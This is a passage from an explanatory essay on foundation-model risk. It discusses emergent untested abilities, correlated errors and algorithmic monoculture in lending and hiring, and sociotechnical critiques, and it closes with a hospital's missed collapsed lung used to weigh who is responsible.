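A forecast of that kind requires a test that someone has run on each version. Suppose a developer tests every version of its model on programming, law exams and essays, but never on chest X-rays. The model's accuracy on X-rays rises smoothly for years. The first person to notice is a radiologist who tries it and gets a surprisingly good report. The ability seems new to her, and she has no figures on how often it fails.

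New prompting techniques can also reveal abilities in models that are already on the market. Wei and colleagues list one, published in 2022, that got GPT-3 to reason in steps without worked examples. OpenAI had released GPT-3 two years earlier, so no test before the release could have used the technique. When a hospital tests a model before approving it, the tests can cover only the abilities that people know how to elicit at the time.

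The number of test cases needed limits how far anyone can close this gap. If each job takes about 300 cases, as in the earlier test of the classifier, 20 jobs take 6,000. If the supplier releases four versions a year, testing them all takes 24,000. The developer has many more jobs to test, including many it hasn't thought of.

Some risks also grow without a sudden jump. Memorisation, for example, increases fairly steadily with model size. Wei and colleagues mention a test on which larger versions of GPT-3 repeated common misconceptions more often than smaller ones did, although a larger model from another family later did well on a multiple-choice version. They rightly say that such trends deserve attention whether or not they meet the definition of emergence.

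If Schaeffer and colleagues are entirely right, Steinhardt's argument becomes somewhat less urgent, but the hospital's problem hardly changes. The problem isn't new, since a classifier can also learn to recognise a patient's race without anyone intending it, but that ability can affect only the one score the classifier produces. A general model accepts any request and can answer in text, so people can find its untested abilities and start relying on them the same day. Emergence increases risk mainly because a model has so many possible uses, and it would do so even if every ability grew linearly.

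### One rejection or five

The case against homogenisation starts from simple probability. Suppose five lenders each wrongly reject 10% of the people who deserve a loan. If their models make errors independently, the chance that all five reject the same deserving person is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00001

or one in 100,000. If all five use the same model in the same way, the chance is one in 10.

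Sharing a model concentrates the same number of mistakes on fewer people. Among 100,000 deserving applicants, the five lenders make 50,000 wrongful rejections either way. With independent models, about 41,000 people suffer at least one, but nearly all of them can borrow from another lender. With a shared model, 10,000 people are rejected by all five lenders and 90,000 by none. Whether that is worse depends on how much harm the rejections do. A single refusal is a nuisance, but being refused by all five lenders may prevent someone from buying a home.

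Real models fall somewhere between these extremes, and even partial overlap in their errors can greatly increase the number of people whom every lender wrongly rejects. If half of each lender's wrongful rejections come from a flaw that all five share, and the rest are independent, about 5,000 people are shut out everywhere. That is half as many as with one shared model, and about 5,000 times as many as with independent models.

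For the same reason, a patient who doubts her result gains little from a second opinion at another hospital if both hospitals use the same model and their doctors follow it.

### When a better algorithm leads to worse decisions

Greater accuracy may not make up for this unfairness. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that decisions as a whole may not improve even if the shared model is better than what each lender used before. "Monoculture", a word from farming, here means that many decision-makers use the same algorithm.

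In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own staff or a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate still available.

A hypothetical case shows how this can go wrong. A firm has three candidates, one good and two equally unsuitable. Its staff rank the good candidate first 60% of the time, and the algorithm does so 70% of the time. When either ranks someone else first, the good candidate is equally likely to come second or third.

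- If both firms use the algorithm, one of them hires the good candidate whenever the algorithm ranks that person first or second, which happens 85% of the time.
- If both use their own staff, the firm that chooses first hires the good candidate 60% of the time. In the other 40%, the second firm's staff judge the remaining two people afresh and pick the good one 70% of the time. The total is 60% + 28%, or 88%.

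Both firms would hire better people if both used their own staff instead of the algorithm, but neither will switch back alone. When both use the algorithm, each gets the good candidate 42.5% of the time. If one returned to its own staff, its chance would fall to 40.5%. They hire worse people when both use the algorithm because they have the same list, so the second decision uses no new information.

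Kleinberg and Raghavan show that, under fairly general conditions, such cases exist for some algorithms that are more accurate than the staff. The loss disappears if the algorithm is accurate enough, which in the invented case means putting the good candidate first more than 76% of the time.

Research on larger markets is more encouraging for applicants. In *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (2023), Peng and Garg find that firms can lose even more when there are many of them, but that monoculture needn't hurt applicants on average, because firms still fill their jobs and the applicants they want can choose among several offers. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) finds that welfare can improve greatly if firms consider that their competitors see the same ranking. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on the loss in one kind of hiring market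 and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to endanger overall welfare there. These results concern average or overall welfare, and some applicants may still be rejected by every firm.

### How similar the errors of language models are

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether using different suppliers is an effective remedy by comparing the mistakes of more than 350 models. For multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong, they counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong answer.

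| | First set of models | Second set of models |
|---|---|---|
| Models compared | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Same wrong answer, on average | 60% | 42% |
| Expected if wrong answers were random | 33% | 13% |

Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. A hospital that bought both models to check one against the other would therefore miss almost all the errors they had in common.

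The comparison with random answers exaggerates the problem somewhat. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even two people who had never met would agree on them more often than chance. Kim and colleagues concede that their measure treats all wrong answers alike. Better models may also agree more because they get only the hardest or most misleading questions wrong.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions. This is weaker evidence than it looks. Two forecasters who said "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, because the same events would surprise both. Some answers may also have been in the models' training data.

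Kim and colleagues then simulated a job market with real CVs. Each of 20 firms interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms had ranked people at random, only 0.3% of applicants would have got no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Many of them may have been unsuitable, so their rejections weren't necessarily unfair. But the variety of models on the market made rejection by every firm much less rare than independent decisions would have.

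In a further simulation, each firm could hire only one person. Among the language-model markets, firms did worst when they all used the same model and best when each used one of five recent models from five different companies. The recent models' errors were more alike than those of models picked at random, but their better accuracy outweighed the loss of variety. So being different is not reason enough for a hospital to choose a poor model.

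### Whether shared failure is new

Organisations used the same flawed products long before foundation models. Epic's sepsis model missed patients with sepsis at one hospital, and other hospitals had bought the same model. Kleinberg and Raghavan quote two legal scholars who say that lenders' "converging methods of credit assessment" failed together when the economy worsened. Sharing data can have the same effect as sharing a model. Bommasani and colleagues point out that image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, often learned the same shortcuts, such as using green grass to recognise a cow.

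Foundation models therefore amplify the risk of shared failure. A fault in Epic's model affects sepsis alerts, but a fault in a general model, such as poor handling of one dialect, could affect the same person's medical notes, job application and benefits claim, which used to depend on unrelated systems. The shared dependence is also harder to see, because two hospitals may buy differently named products from different companies without knowing that both are adaptations of one model.

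Sharing a model can also make rare faults easier to find and correct, which the simple calculation leaves out. Suppose a fault affects one X-ray in 10,000. A group of hospitals that takes 10,000 X-rays a year sees it about once, and probably puts it down to bad luck. If 200 such groups use the same model and pool their reports, they see about 200 cases a year, and a single correction can help all of them. But somebody has to collect the reports. Bommasani and colleagues noted in 2021 that companies that adapt a model had no automatic way to tell its developer about faults. They proposed public reporting channels and labels that name the model each product is built on.

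### Critics who look beyond the model

Everything so far treats risk as something to find by studying models. Andrew Selbst and colleagues criticised this approach in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019), which is about fair machine learning in general. Computer scientists use abstraction, treating a system as a box with inputs and outputs and ignoring what surrounds it. This helps them build software, but Selbst and colleagues argue that fairness is a property of the people, rules and machines together. For example, testing a tool that advises judges shows little about fairness if judges follow its advice for some defendants and ignore it for others.

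"Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems" describes several traps that follow from designing a system without regard to its social context. The "portability trap" fits foundation models particularly well because portability is their main selling point. Programmers like code that works anywhere, but a tool designed for one social setting may mislead people in another.

*AI safety is not a model property* (2024), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the related argument that the main defences against misuse have to be outside the model, such as in email filters and browsers. A phishing email, for example, may contain only a reminder of a deadline and a request to open a link. The harm is in the linked page, which is not shown to the model. A developer can't train the model to refuse to write such emails without also making it refuse ordinary office messages.

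Their argument also applies to accidents. The model produces the same words, "No collapsed lung seen", whether a second doctor is about to examine the patient or the patient is about to board a plane, but they are dangerous only in the second case.

Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, start from the people affected. They reviewed 167 papers and sorted the risks and harms into 14 categories, according to whether they affect individuals, society or the natural environment. They argue that governments have focused on technical safety and speculative catastrophes and neglected harms that are already happening, especially to marginalised groups. Their review covers the harms that researchers worry about but doesn't measure how often each one occurs. It also stops in 2023, and some dangers that looked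 speculative then look less so now.

In one of their examples, a company discovers that its software for screening job applicants is racially biased. Civil society groups see a violation of people's rights, while the company may see a threat to its reputation. The choice of description matters because the two risks have different remedies. Better publicity would reduce the risk to the company's reputation without helping the applicants.

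*Risks of AI Foundation Models in Education* (Blodgett and Madaio, 2021) criticises the Stanford report's hopes for teaching. Teachers and the public normally argue about what children should learn. The developer of a foundation model makes many of those choices through the training data, before any school is involved. For instance, a filter used to clean one large collection of web text removed disproportionately many passages in African American English. A writing tutor trained on such text might push pupils towards the dominant dialect, and their teacher could do little about it. Blodgett and Madaio are as worried about homogenisation as Bommasani and colleagues, but they think the problem is who gets to decide, which a more accurate model wouldn't change.

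### What only developers can fix

The writing tutor also shows the limits of looking only at use. A school can't put back text that the developer removed before training, and a hospital can't take memorised records out of a hosted model or add X-rays of the kinds of patient the developer left out. If the developer doesn't correct such faults, every customer has to work around them separately, and some won't know they exist. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that foundation model developers have a greater duty of care than ordinary developers, because their choices affect so many people. This seems right, and it is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's phishing example, which shows that some harms can't be prevented inside the model. Developers can still prevent many others there.

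Defenders of the technical description also say that regulators need something they can measure. A regulator can check how much computation went into a model, or how it scores on a test, before anyone uses it, but can't inspect every ward where a doctor might type a question. This is a good practical argument for some rules about models, but a weaker argument for focusing on them than it first appears, because the results of using a model can be measured too. The share of wrong reports that radiologists catch, for example, is a better measure of patients' safety than the amount of computation. Regulators measure models partly because there are few of them and their developers keep records.

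The two camps agree on more than their slogans suggest. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that it is easier to reason about the social effects of a specific system with specific users than about those of a foundation model that could be adapted to many uses. They also want legal standards for adapted models in fields such as medical diagnosis, hiring and lending. The two camps disagree mainly about where to look first and whom to hold responsible.

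### One missed lung

Suppose a man comes to the hospital after a fall. He can't stand, so staff X-ray him lying down, which makes a collapsed lung harder to see because the air collects at the front of the chest. The software finds nothing wrong. The radiologist, who has a long queue, glances at the image and agrees, and by morning the man is in intensive care.

Each description directs attention to different people, and the answer also depends on which product the hospital bought.

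| Description | If the classifier missed it | If the general model missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Emergence | Its developer, if the training set had too few X-rays of patients lying down | The developer, for not knowing how well its model reads such X-rays, and the hospital, for relying on an ability nobody had tested |
| Homogenisation | Its developer, if the same product misses such patients in other hospitals | The developer, if products that other companies built on the model have the same fault |
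| The model in use | The hospital, if it ignored a warning not to use the product on such patients | The hospital, if it skipped its own tests, and the supplier, if it advertised the model for this job |
| Social context | Managers who set the reading targets | The same managers, and those who decided whose X-rays to collect for training |

The radiologist signed the report, so she is the person most likely to be blamed if nobody investigates further. She may deserve some of the blame, but if she had 200 X-rays to read before noon, giving the same workload to another radiologist won't protect the next patient.

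These answers are compatible, because holding one party responsible doesn't make another less responsible. In the earlier invented example, the general model made 400 errors a year and staff missed 30% of them, so 120 got through. If either the developer halved the model's errors or the hospital halved the share that staff miss, 60 would get through. If both acted, only 30 would. The developer and the hospital could each have prevented half the harm, so neither can excuse itself by pointing to the other.

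Finding the cause takes evidence about both the software and the radiologists. The hospital can check whether the software misses other patients who were lying down, and how long radiologists spend on images that it reports as normal. It can also ask other hospitals whether they have had the same trouble. With the classifier, it can run the X-ray again on the same weights. With a hosted general model, the supplier may have changed the version since that night, and the hospital may not know which other products use the model. Bommasani and colleagues warn that tracing a harm to its source achieves little unless someone can assign responsibility and the injured person can seek redress. The hospital can at least record the model's name and version on every report to give an investigator a starting point.
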